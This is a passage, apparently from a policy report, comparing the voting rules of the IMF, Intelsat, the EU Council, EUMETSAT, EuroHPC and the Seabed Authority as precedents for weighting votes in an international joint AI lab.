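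In April 2025, ministers asked the Executive Board for principles to guide later reforms of quota shares, and the Board produced the Diriyah Guiding Principles a year later. The principles call for quota shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while protecting the poorest members' shares and avoiding excessive change in any single review. They contain no figures or timetable. They also note that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still works and have agreed to develop a new one. The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, thinks the IMF is unlikely to use the principles to rebalance votes, and reports that the spring meetings of 2026 produced no agreement on vote shares.

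On 14 October 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking Congress's approval for the 50% increase, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). In early December, after the fourth deadline had passed, the IMF's page on members' votes still described the quotas under the 2010 reform.

### Two proposals for new shares

Colodenco and her co-authors calculated the effect of redistributing all IMF quotas strictly according to the 2008 formula. The US would fall to 13.99% of the votes and lose its veto, while China would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. Many of the poorest countries would lose quota shares, and sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America would be among the regions most exposed to losses because their economies have grown slowly. Colodenco and her co-authors consider the loss of the US veto a non-starter in current negotiations, although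 they accept that objections to giving one country so much control are legitimate.

One proposal is to restore basic votes to their original level and also give China a larger quota. Restoring basic votes alone would help the vast majority of developing countries but reduce China's share.

If basic votes made up 11.3% of the IMF's total votes and quotas stayed at their 2025 levels, each member would have about 3,177 basic votes instead of 1,452. Tuvalu's vote share would double to 0.06%, and Ethiopia's would rise from 0.088% to 0.115%. China's would fall to 5.7% and the US's to 15.5%, which is still enough for a veto. The US would lose its veto only if basic votes exceeded about 14% of the total. Even then, it could block quota increases like the present one, because the consent rule counts only quotas.

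These results explain much of the deadlock. A strict formula hurts the US and many of the poorest countries, while more basic votes hurt China. Any reform therefore has to compensate some members to win the required 85% of the votes.

### The case for the present shares

Aaron Ranck and Tenley Smith work for the Bretton Woods Committee, an American group that supports the IMF and the World Bank. They favour the 50% increase because it leaves the shares unchanged, so the US keeps its veto and no other country gains power relative to the rest. They add that the larger quota would cost the US little, since its commitment to the NAB would shrink, and that quotas are a more reliable source of money than temporary loans. This is a good argument for getting the increase through Congress, but it gives China or Indonesia much less reason to accept the present shares.

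Bessent says that the IMF already has enough money, that future reviews should start from how much it needs, and that any realignment of shares should follow members' positions in the world economy and a new formula. But members normally shift shares by distributing new quotas, so if the IMF needs no more money, there is no obvious occasion to shift them. Agreeing on a new formula would also be much harder than agreeing that one is needed. The US produces about a quarter of world GDP at market exchange rates, so it would gain from a formula that relied mostly on that figure, whereas Colodenco and colleagues want purchasing power parity to count for more.

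A better argument for keeping the present shares is that many of the poorest members would have smaller shares under the formula, so stability benefits them as well as the US. But the IMF could protect these members directly, as the Diriyah principles propose, without freezing everyone else's share.

### Using a formula in a lab

A joint AI lab with weighted votes would need a formula to set them, and the IMF's experience suggests that the rule for updating the formula matters at least as much as the weights. The IMF's 2010 reform took five years to come into force. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the rate Abecassis and colleagues assume. At that rate, the cost of a leading training run would rise about 80-fold in five years, so a member's contribution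 could change greatly before its votes did.

Letting members veto cuts to their own voting shares would be a mistake. Suppose B and C swap places as contributors in the earlier example of a lab with shares of 52%, 30% and 18%. If changing the shares takes 85% of the votes, B can block the change and keep its 30% for as long as it likes.

The lab's treaty could instead require a recalculation on a fixed date, with the new shares applying unless two-thirds of the votes, counted on the old shares, rejected them. B would then need A's help to stop the change. A could still side with B for its own reasons, but doing nothing would no longer preserve the old shares. Intelsat went further and recalculated its members' investment shares every year from their use of the satellites.

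## Votes that follow use and investment: Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it in 1964 and transferred its business to a private company in 2001. Its members shared the cost of an expensive new technology, sold its services, and had votes that depended on how much they used it. In those respects it is a closer precedent for a joint AI lab than CERN, which does not sell services.

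Each state signed a treaty, then either invested in the system directly or chose a telecoms body to invest for it. The UK chose its Postmaster General. The US chose Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962 and that managed the satellites in the early years. Members put in capital and paid charges for the capacity they used, and those charges funded repayments and a return on the capital. Joseph Pelton writes in *INTELSAT* that the organisation had 110 member countries and served 170 countries and territories.

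### The temporary rules of 1964

The founders had to divide the votes before there was any use to measure, because the first satellite was not launched until 1965. They relied on forecasts of how much long-distance telephone traffic would be suitable for satellites in 1968. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds that the forecasts included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

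A member's quota was both the percentage of the costs it paid and its number of votes. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints the treaty, which lists quotas for 19 founders. Newcomers could together take up to 17% of the total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion.

| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
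|---|---|---|
| US | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| 15 European states | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1% at the start and at least 50.5% afterwards, but the treaty lists 61.0%, which makes the later minimum 50.6% (83% of 61.0%). Most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the US could make them alone while these rules lasted.

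The US needed other members' votes on fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and charges. The total votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which at the start meant 73.5 votes out of 100. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5, so the US needed at least 4 from Europe. The European states could block any of these decisions if they voted together.

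But they could not block everything for long. If the members had not agreed after 60 days on the satellites for the first global network, or on a related budget item, contract or launch, the margin fell to 8.5 votes, exactly the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. According to Forethought, the US had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

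The margins stayed the same while the quotas shrank, which could have changed whose votes could decide the outcome. With newcomers at the full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would no longer have had enough votes to supply the smaller margin. The newcomers could have supplied either margin without any founder's help, and Europe would have lost its power to block. This may have made little difference in practice, because Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously.

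European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but accepted these terms because they realised that they lacked the technology. In return for a quick agreement on terms that favoured it, the US promised to negotiate permanent rules within a few years, by which time everyone expected its technical lead to be smaller.

### What the US proposed and what it got

In *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), the US government opened the debate over the permanent rules. It conceded that by 1969 the quotas would probably be very different from actual use, partly because the forecasts had properly accounted only for telephone calls. It called use the "fairest and most logical way" to set members' shares and proposed recalculating them every year.

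The negotiations ran from 1969 to 1971, and the permanent rules took effect in February 1973. The US got the basis it wanted for the shares but much less control than it had asked for.

| | US proposal, 1967 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for shares | Use, recalculated yearly | Use, recalculated yearly |
| Most votes one member can have | 50% | 40% |
| Smallest share | About 0.025% | 0.05% |
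| Assembly of all members | Majority of members, with two-thirds of the shares | Two-thirds of states, with one vote each |
| Main decisions of the board | Two-thirds of the votes | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four Governors, or all Governors but three |

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) created three voting bodies. The Assembly of Parties consisted of the states and dealt with general policy and changes to the treaty. The Meeting of Signatories consisted of the investors, which were the states or the telecoms bodies they had chosen. Both gave every member one vote and required a two-thirds majority of those voting on matters of substance. Forethought is therefore mistaken in describing the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by use.

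Only the Board of Governors had weighted votes. It had about twenty members and did most of Intelsat's work, including planning the satellites, approving budgets and contracts, setting charges and appointing the director general, whom the Assembly had to confirm. A member needed a large enough investment share to get its own seat. Smaller members could combine their shares to get one, and up to five regional groups of at least five members could each have a seat however little they had invested.

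Equal votes still limited Intelsat's growth. The members' net capital, plus what Intelsat had already committed to spend, could not exceed $500 million. The Board could go 10% over this ceiling, but only the Meeting of Signatories, where the smallest member's vote counted as much as the US's, could raise it further. The Board's largest investors could therefore choose which satellites to build, but they needed the Meeting's approval to expand Intelsat beyond that limit.

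### How use became votes

The detailed rules were in a companion Operating Agreement. The Republic of Cyprus reprinted it in English in its 1998 ratification law, *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών*. Members amended the article on shares in 1995 and 1996, but the steps below follow the original text, using a made-up member, X, as the example.

1. Intelsat added up the charges that X owed over six months and divided them by the number of days for which it owed them. Suppose X owed $9.1 million over 182 days, or $50,000 a day.
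2. X's investment share was its percentage of all members' use. If the members together owed $1.25 million a day, X's share was 4%. A member that used nothing still had a share of 0.05%.
3. X had to supply 4% of any new capital. When the Board called for $100 million for a satellite, X paid $4 million. X also received 4% of whatever Intelsat paid back to its investors.
4. X owned 4% of Intelsat. If the books valued the organisation at $400 million, after depreciation and debts, X's stake was worth $16 million.
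5. X's votes on the Board came only from the part of its share that reflected international traffic, plus domestic traffic that crossed the sea, foreign territory or exceptional natural barriers. If a quarter of X's use was ordinary domestic traffic, X had 3 votes instead of 4.

Intelsat recalculated the shares every 1 March and whenever a member joined or left, and the new shares did not need approval. Votes changed only once a year, at the next ordinary Meeting of Signatories.

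A member whose share rose had to buy the increase from the members whose shares fell. The *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) gives the example of a member moving from 3% to 4%. That member would pay Intelsat 1% of $400 million, or $4 million, and Intelsat would pass the money on to the sellers. Since the price came from the accounts, the members did not have to negotiate it.

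X could also ask for a smaller share than its use implied, down to the 3% it had before. Intelsat granted the request only if other members volunteered to take up the difference. The volunteers paid for the extra share and got more votes until the next 1 March. Members could therefore buy votes at Intelsat, unlike at the IMF, but only votes that another member had turned down.

### The 40% cap and the two ways to pass a decision

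No Governor could cast more than 40% of the votes on the Board. Any excess was split equally among the other Governors. Suppose a Board has 21 Governors and all their use counts towards votes. If one Governor has an investment share of 52%, it is 12 percentage points above the cap, and each of the other 20 gets 0.6 of a point.

| Governor | Investment share | Votes after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 40% |
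| B | 14% | 14.6% |
| C | 10% | 10.6% |
| D | 7% | 7.6% |
| Each of 17 others | 1% | 1.6% |

Equal parts help small members most. B gains 4% more votes than its investment would give it, and each of the 17 gains 60%.

The Governors had to try for unanimity first. If they failed, they could pass a substantive decision with two-thirds of the votes, as long as at least four Governors agreed. A, B and C have only 65.2% between them, but any fourth Governor takes them past the threshold. The other 20 Governors have 60% together, so A could still block every decision under this rule. To remove that veto, the cap would have to be below a third instead of 40%.

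The Governors could also pass a decision if all but three of them agreed, however few votes they held. In the example, any 18 of the 21 would be enough, so A would need three allies to block a decision. D and the 17 smallest members could even outvote A, B and C, which supply 76% of the capital. That would be an extreme case, since the small members would be asking the others to pay for the decision. But a large member with almost no allies could not hold up the organisation for long, whereas the US can at the IMF.

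These thresholds suit a board of about twenty. A lab with three members could never have four Governors in favour, and "all but three" would mean no Governors.

### Why Intelsat's shares moved and the IMF's stuck

Changing the IMF's quotas takes 85% of the votes, while Intelsat's shares changed automatically unless someone intervened. This explains much of the difference between the two organisations, but not why governments accepted an automatic rule for Intelsat and not for the IMF.

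Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) attributes the difference to competition. Some kinds of work, such as development aid, attract many providers, so a dissatisfied member can take its business elsewhere and the organisation has to adjust to keep it. Other kinds, such as crisis lending, favour a single provider, and members who dislike their share have nowhere else to go. Lipscy argues that crisis lending needs one institution that can watch every country's finances, find large sums quickly and take the blame for unpopular conditions. Lipscy's earlier article, *Explaining Institutional Change*, predicts that organisations facing severe competition will quickly reflect changes in members' power and interests.

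The history of the two Intelsat agreements fits this fairly well. In 1964 Europe could not build a rival system and accepted an American majority. By 1971 the American lead was shrinking, and the US lost its guaranteed majority and its company's permanent role as manager. It also lost part of its case against separate regional systems. The rules also made leaving cheap by requiring Intelsat to pay a departing member the book value of its share, less its part of existing commitments.

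The timing is a problem for the theory, however. Forethought describes Intelsat as a near-monopoly in international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet-led alternative, Intersputnik, appeared in 1971 and stayed tiny, regional systems became serious competitors in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. But the yearly recalculation took effect in 1973, and the dominant member had proposed it in 1967. Severe competition therefore can't have caused the rule, although the expectation of competition might have.

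A simpler explanation for the American proposal is that losing votes came with some compensation. A member whose use fell would have to finance less of the system and would get money back for the part it gave up. A country that loses quota share at the IMF gets nothing comparable. This compensation would have made an automatic rule easier to accept even without any rivals.

It is hard to separate these explanations by comparing Intelsat with the IMF, because the two differed in both competition and voting rules. Lipscy's comparison of the IMF with the World Bank is a better test, since they weight votes in similar ways. Competition probably helps explain why Intelsat's members agreed to the permanent rules. It explains much less about why the shares moved every year afterwards, which was a result of the formula in those rules.

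### Why its members privatised it

By the 1990s Intelsat was in trouble for reasons that had little to do with votes. Katkin, in *Communication Breakdown*, points to competition from private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables. According to Forethought, this competition did so much damage because the treaty required Intelsat to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service. When Intelsat had to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor ones, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also gave the US less reason to support a global system in order to win over developing countries.

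In 2001 the members transferred the satellites and the commercial business to a private company. ITSO, the small intergovernmental body that remained, describes this as a way to keep the system viable in a changed market. The company is no longer independent. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, approved the transfer of Intelsat's licences to its competitor SES. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026) still discusses how to ensure that the company provides enough money for ITSO, which oversees it.

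Intelsat's weighted votes probably did not cause its loss of traffic to cables, which would have taken the same traffic from an organisation with equal votes. Its board was also better placed than most to react, because voting shares were adjusted every year and no single member had a veto.

Equal voting may have done some harm. The treaty required uniform pricing, and amendments went through the Assembly, where poorer states that benefited from low prices had as many votes as the countries whose traffic subsidized those prices. This would have made it difficult to abandon uniform pricing while keeping Intelsat public. Still, there were good reasons for the rule, and protecting small users was part of the treaty's purpose.

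Use-based shares could also have weakened Intelsat more gradually. As rich countries moved their calls to cables, their share of satellite use fell, and their ownership and votes fell with it. The richest members then had less and less reason to care what happened to Intelsat. No source here measures this effect, so it is only a plausible guess, but a joint AI lab should take it seriously. If its largest members found better models elsewhere, a use-based rule would reduce their payments just when the lab needed money to catch up.

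### Should an AI lab's votes follow use?

Use was a sensible basis for Intelsat's votes because every call went through satellites it owned, so it could calculate each member's share from its own bills. An AI lab that ran its models centrally could do the same with its charges for computing time. But if members ran the model in their own countries, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, the lab would have to rely on them to report their use. If it published the model for anyone to download, it could not count use at all.

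Cheating would also be easier in an AI lab than it was in Intelsat. Few governments would have paid for thousands of pointless satellite circuits to gain a vote, but AI agents can generate an almost unlimited number of requests. If the lab copied Intelsat and paid out part of its charges in proportion to investment shares, a member with half of the shares would also get back half of that part of what it paid.

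A new lab would have no use to measure in its first years, when it would make some of its most important decisions, so it would have to begin with a forecast, as Intelsat did. Forecasting national AI use several years ahead is much harder than forecasting telephone calls, and each state would argue for the measure that gave it the most votes. The resulting gains would be larger than the one the United States made at Intelsat by counting calls to Hawaii.

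The most serious objection to basing votes on use is that a state's use of a model reflects how much it benefits but is a poor guide to how much it could be harmed. A bad decision about satellites mainly hurt the people who used them. If the lab released a model that helped criminals attack hospitals' computers, states that had hardly used it would be victims as well. Heavy users would have the most votes on release and also the most to lose from a delay. They would suffer most from a model that was merely unreliable, but that kind of failure is less frightening.

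Use would be a better basis for votes on running the service, such as setting prices and sharing scarce capacity, than for votes on training or release. A lab could also leave some use out of the count, as Intelsat did with ordinary domestic traffic. Military use is an obvious candidate, because members would not want other members to audit it. Forethought leaves open what should determine votes in its proposed American-led project.

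The rule for compensating members would be useful whatever the votes depended on, because the lab would not need to negotiate an entry price for each newcomer. Suppose a lab trains a model in 2027 for the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project, and writes off the cost evenly over two years. A country that joins a year later with a 5% share would pay 5% of the remaining $1.4 billion, or $70 million, to the members whose shares shrink.

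Members would probably argue about the two years instead, since a longer period makes newcomers pay more. Unlike a share in a satellite, a share in a model is hard to give back, because a member that sold part of its stake would keep everything its researchers had learned and any copy of the model it already ran at home.

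## Votes by population, and rules that require two majorities

Under a pure population rule, a member's vote share equals its share of the member states' total population, regardless of how much it pays or how much it uses the lab. CERN, ESA, the IMF and Intelsat all allocate votes without regard to population, and large contributors have good reason to prefer that. If Germany, Canada and India ran a lab together under a population rule, India would have about 92% of the votes.

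The main variant gives each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population, so a country with 100 times as many people as another gets 10 times as many votes. India's share in the example would fall to 71%, still enough to decide most things alone. The square-root rule makes more difference in a larger group where no member is far more populous than the rest. The table applies each rule to five of the EU's 27 members, using the 2026 populations in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025).

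| Member | One state, one vote | Square root of population | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.7% | 10.0% | 18.5% |
| Poland | 3.7% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Netherlands | 3.7% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Denmark | 3.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Malta | 3.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

### Penrose's argument for the square root

The square root looks like an arbitrary compromise, but there is a mathematical argument for it. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, made it in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). Penrose wanted every citizen to have the same influence on a council of national delegates, whichever country the citizen lived in. The argument runs as follows:

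1. Citizens vote at home, and the delegate then votes as the national majority wants. One citizen's vote changes the delegate's position only if the other voters split evenly.
2. Suppose each voter decides independently, as if by tossing a fair coin. Among n voters, the chance of an even split is about 0.8/√n. That is 1 in 1,250 for a million voters and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million.
3. The delegate's vote matters only if it tips the council. When the council has many members and none of them dominates, the chance of this is roughly proportional to the delegate's number of votes.
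4. A citizen's influence is the product of these two chances. To make it equal everywhere, a delegate's votes have to rise with √n and so cancel out the 1/√n.

If votes were proportional to population, a citizen of a country with 100 million voters would have 10 times as much influence as a citizen of a country with one million. With equal votes, the citizen of the larger country would have a tenth as much influence as the citizen of the smaller one.

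This argument depends on the coin tosses in step 2, which are a poor model of real voters. If voters did toss coins, the winning side in a country with 10 million voters would lead by about 2,500 votes on average, or 0.025%. National votes are hardly ever that close, because voters follow the same news, live in the same economy and belong to the same few parties.

Suppose instead that any level of support between 0% and 100% is equally likely in each country. The chance of an even split in a country of n voters is then about 1/n, so giving every citizen equal influence requires votes in proportion to population, not its square root. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) checked the two models against American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote was close to 1/n, and concluded that votes in proportion to population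 are basically fair.

Defenders of the square root rule reply that a treaty lasts for decades, so its drafters should ignore how people happen to vote today. This is a good reason to ignore which way each country leans, but a much weaker reason to assume that a country's voters don't lean together at all, since they always have.

Step 1 would also be doubtful for a joint AI lab. Few voters will have a view on the size of next year's training run, and some members might not hold free elections. Governments have not been keen on the square-root rule either. Poland campaigned for it when the EU was renegotiating its voting rules in 2007, but lost.

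### The EU Council counts states and people

In the EU Council, ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws. Since 2014 they have used a double majority of states and people. From 1957 until then, each government had an assigned number of votes. Forethought describes the numbers in the last version of that system as simply negotiated. *New method of calculating a qualified majority*, a page from Germany's statistics office, Destatis, says the change was meant to make decisions easier and to come closer to the principle of "one citizen - one vote".

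The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* explains the present rule, which the Council uses for about 80% of EU legislation. At least 55% of the states (15 of 27) must vote in favour and represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal doesn't come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 states.

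Requiring majorities of both states and population prevents a group of small states or a few large ones from deciding alone. The 15 smallest states meet the state requirement but have only 13.7% of the population. The five largest meet the population requirement with 66.0%, but they are ten states short of the 15 required.

By itself, the population test would also give the largest states a strong veto, since Germany, France and Italy together have 46.8% of the population and need only a little more than 35% to block. The EU therefore requires at least four states for a blocking minority based on population. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* says this was meant to prevent a very small number of populous states from stopping a decision. Intelsat's rule that all Governors but three could pass a decision, however few votes they held, had a similar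 effect. But Germany, France and Italy can still block a decision with the support of one more state, even one as small as Malta.

States that fall short of a blocking minority can still ask for more time. CVCE, an archive on European integration, summarises a declaration on this attached to the treaty that introduced the double majority. The Council postpones the vote if opponents have at least 55% of the population, or 55% of the number of states, needed to block. The population threshold is about 19.3% of the total, so Germany and Croatia could just reach it together. The Council then has to look for a solution within a reasonable time, but the opponents get no veto.

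A requirement of four blocking states would make little sense in a lab with five members. The EU has a more flexible rule for policies in which only some states take part. To block a proposal, the opponents must include the smallest number of states that together hold more than 35% of the participants' population, plus one more. If the two largest members of a lab held 40% between them, they would need a third member to block.

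The EU also keeps its weights up to date more easily than the IMF does. Every January, the Council must replace the population figures with those available to the EU's statistical office the previous September, and nobody negotiates over them. Population has other faults, but it is a better basis for an automatic rule than compute or economic strength because it is easy to count and almost impossible to inflate.

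### States and money at the Global Environment Facility

Other bodies that require two majorities measure one of them by financial contributions instead of population. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) finances environmental projects, mostly in developing countries, and the World Bank is trustee of its fund. The GEF's founding Instrument, which states agreed on in Geneva in March 1994, requires its council to seek consensus first. If this fails and a member insists on a formal vote, a proposal needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that provide 60% of total contributions.

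Developing countries make up far more than 40% of the participants and a few rich donors supply far more than 40% of the money, so each group can block the other. The council's seats reflect a similar compromise. The rules of procedure in GEF (2024) give 16 of the 32 seats to developing countries, 14 to developed countries, and 2 to central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The rules also quote the Instrument's requirement to represent all participants fairly while "giving due weight to the funding efforts of all donors".

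The GEF counts everything a country has contributed since the fund began, so a generous founder keeps much of its weight after it starts paying less. In a slowly growing fund, this would make the shares outdated, much like the IMF's. The problem would be smaller in an AI lab. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Abecassis and colleagues assume, the latest year's payments would make up about 58% of everything members had ever paid.

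### EUMETSAT's different majorities for different decisions

EUMETSAT, the organisation that runs Europe's weather satellites, goes further and varies both thresholds with the decision. Each state has one vote, as at CERN and ESA, which also count money for some purposes. The convention in EUMETSAT's *Basic Documents* (2017) sets these requirements:

| Decision | States in favour | Share of contributions |
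|---|---|---|
| Admit a state, start a mandatory programme, or accept a cost overrun above 10% | All members | No separate test |
| Adopt financial rules, expel a member, or set the policy for distributing satellite data | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds |
| Adopt most annual budgets, or accept an overrun of up to 10% | Half of those voting | Two-thirds |
| Appoint the director-general | Two-thirds of those voting | None |
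| Run an optional programme | One-third of the participants voting | Two-thirds |

EUMETSAT's budget rule used to be stricter. An earlier text of its convention, reprinted by the Japanese space agency JAXA, required the annual budget to be approved by two-thirds of the states, providing at least two-thirds of the contributions. The present text, in force since November 2000, keeps that rule only for the first satellite programme. The change made it easier to pass a budget against the wishes of small payers, but not against those of large payers. Small payers can still veto any new mandatory programme.

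In optional programmes, a state's share for voting purposes cannot exceed 30%, even if it pays more. Because the threshold is two-thirds, a cap just below one-third looks designed to prevent a single state from blocking. Whether it does depends on what happens to the excess. If one state pays 40% and the others share its extra 10 points, as Intelsat's Governors did, the others have 70% and can act without it. If the extra points disappear and the total stays at 100, the others have only 60% and the state can still block. The convention doesn't specify which rule applies, but a lab's treaty should.

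### How EuroHPC divides its votes

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) combines most of these rules. It buys and runs supercomputers for the EU, and its members are the EU (represented by the Commission), about thirty states and two industry associations. Under its statutes, published on EUR-Lex, the Governing Board should try for consensus before it votes. The EU has half of the votes and must cast them as a block. How the states divide the other half depends on the decision.

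- For administration, such as appointing the executive director or adopting the administrative budget, all participating states have equal votes. A decision needs the Union and at least half of the states' votes.
- For planning new supercomputers and choosing who will host them, only the EU's member states vote, and a decision needs the Union and the EU Council's 55% and 65%.
- For research, training and international cooperation, a proposal has to pass two rounds. The first requires the Union and 55% of the states' equal votes, and the second uses the EU Council's percentages again.
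- For tenders for a particular machine, or for handing it over to its host, the states' votes follow what each has committed to that machine. A decision needs 75% of all votes, including those of absent members.

The last rule gives the largest payer a lot of power. Suppose three states supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the states' money for a supercomputer. They have 30, 15 and 5 votes, and the Union has 50. The Union and the largest payer can reach the required 75, but the Union and the two smaller payers have only 70. Any state that provides more than half of the states' share can therefore veto decisions about that machine. States that pay nothing towards it have no vote on it.

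In-kind contributions to a machine count towards these votes only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance. This makes it harder for a state to gain votes by overvaluing its own electricity or buildings. A member that defaults on its payments loses its vote until it has paid.

The Union can veto any decision, because none can pass without its 50% of the votes. Its share of the votes is about the same as its share of the public money, since the states have to match its contribution of up to €4.1 billion. The private members have no votes, but the heads of the two associations may attend board meetings and join the discussion as observers.

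### The 2026 rules for AI gigafactories

In January 2026 the EU extended EuroHPC's work to AI gigafactories, computing centres large enough to train and run very large AI models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) puts the cost of each at €3–5 billion and the number of advanced chips at more than 100,000, about four times as many as the largest existing EuroHPC centre has.

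The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) adds two voting rules. Planning the gigafactories, selecting the consortia that will build and operate them, and setting the terms of the Union's access all need the Union's support and the EU Council's double majority. Votes on decisions about the public body that oversees a particular gigafactory are weighted by contributions to it, with the same 75% threshold as for supercomputers. Only financial contributions count here, so a state can't earn votes by supplying land or power.

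The states that pay for a gigafactory therefore largely don't control the selection. The states that pay for an ordinary supercomputer have the decisive votes on which tender wins, whereas the wider membership selects a gigafactory's consortium under the double majority, and the consortium usually chooses the suppliers. But no state has to pay for a gigafactory it never wanted, because each state commits its money voluntarily before the call opens.

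Private companies pay for most of a gigafactory. The Union covers up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, one or more states must at least match it, and the consortium pays the rest. If the states also pay exactly 17%, the consortium pays 66%, plus the running costs. It gets no votes on EuroHPC's board in return, but it runs the facility. The public body can only stop it from taking certain steps without approval, such as signing worrying access deals with foreign entities, changing who controls the gigafactory, or significantly changing its purpose.

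EuroHPC's arrangement is probably the closest existing precedent for a lab like EFAI, which also relies on private money. It reserves votes for governments and gives companies management rights. Its list of decisions that need public approval doesn't include releasing a model, which is a weakness for a lab that develops them. EuroHPC supplies computing time, and whoever trains a model with that time normally decides what to do with it.

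All national delegations voted for the regulation, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), although a qualified majority would have been enough. This suggests governments don't find it strange to use several voting rules in one body, at least if they already know each rule from elsewhere.

### Chambers at the International Seabed Authority

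The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, protects special interests by dividing voters into chambers. Its council has 36 members with one vote each. Four seats go to large consumers of the kinds of minerals found on the seabed, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, and four to countries that export such minerals from mines on land. Each of these groups is a chamber, and the developing states among the other 24 members form the fourth.

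When consensus fails, a decision on a matter of substance needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. A tie within a chamber is not enough to block a decision, but three of the four investors can block a proposal that the other 33 members support. The whole council must reach consensus on how to divide the proceeds of mining.

Dividing members into chambers weights their votes by role, so they don't have to agree on a weighting formula. A joint AI lab could have one chamber for the states that supply compute, another for those that supply money, and a third for everyone else. But the members would still have to agree on who belongs in which chamber, and a very small chamber would let a few states block decisions.

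Forethought reports that the US wanted weighted votes and refused to join the Law of the Sea treaty without them. This explains part of the American position in 1982 but very little of what happened later. The Reagan administration, which rejected the treaty that year, did ask for a decision-making role that reflected members' interests and financial contributions. It also objected to limits on production, forced transfers of mining technology, and the possibility that amendments would bind the US without its consent.

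A 1994 agreement removed or changed the provisions behind these objections. It introduced the voting chambers, reserved a seat among the consumers for the US, and gave the five largest contributors seats on a finance committee that decides matters of substance by consensus. The US signed the agreement, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the treaty.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and its 1994 implementing agreement by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate did not vote either time. In 2012, 34 senators said they were opposed, which is enough to defeat a treaty. Opponents mostly argued about American sovereignty and about paying royalties to an international body. The US stayed out even after winning voting rules that strongly protected its interests. As with the IMF's 2010 reform, the executive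 branch had accepted a deal that Congress then held up.

### What a second majority prevents and what it costs

In a hypothetical lab with five members, A pays 40% of the costs, B 25%, C 15%, and D and E 10% each. There are 32 possible combinations of members in support of a proposal, including the one in which nobody supports it.

| A proposal needs | Combinations that pass | Result if A and B disagree with C, D and E |
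|---|---|---|
| 60% of states | 16 of 32 | C, D and E win |
| 60% of the money | 13 of 32 | A and B win |
| 60% of both | 12 of 32 | Nobody wins |
| Two-thirds of both | 5 of 32 | Nobody wins |

If votes are counted only by state, C, D and E can spend A's and B's money although they pay 35% of the bill. A and B can ignore the others if votes depend only on contributions. Requiring 60% of the states and 60% of contributions prevents both outcomes, and it seems to block few decisions, since 12 combinations of members can still pass one. Raising both thresholds to two-thirds blocks many more. It also gives A a veto, because the other four members together pay only 60%.

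But counting combinations understates how much harder a double majority makes it to pass decisions. It applies Penrose's coin-toss assumption to governments, treating every combination of votes as equally likely. In practice, large and small payers tend to disagree as groups, especially about budgets. Either single majority would settle such a dispute, but a double majority lets each side block the other, so deadlock is most likely on the questions that divide members most.

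The harm a deadlock does depends on what happens when nothing passes. If a lab's members can't agree on a budget, its next model may come too late to be useful. If they can't agree to publish a model, it stays private and they can vote again next month, whereas publication is irreversible. It would therefore make sense to require a larger majority for release than for the budget. EUMETSAT does something similar. Its policy on distributing data needs the support of two-thirds of the states and its annual budget only half, and in both cases the supporting states must contribute two-thirds of the money. But delay can also do harm. A member that urgently needed a new model to find flaws in its hospitals' software would have reason to complain if two other members were holding it back. The treaty could require a high double majority for publishing a model and a lower one for letting members use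 it.

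## Measuring contributions of money, computing power and expertise

Any rule that weights votes by contributions, including the money half of a double majority, needs a single number for each state. Cash is fairly easy to count, but the states that might found a joint AI lab have very different things to offer, many of which have no obvious price.

### What members could bring

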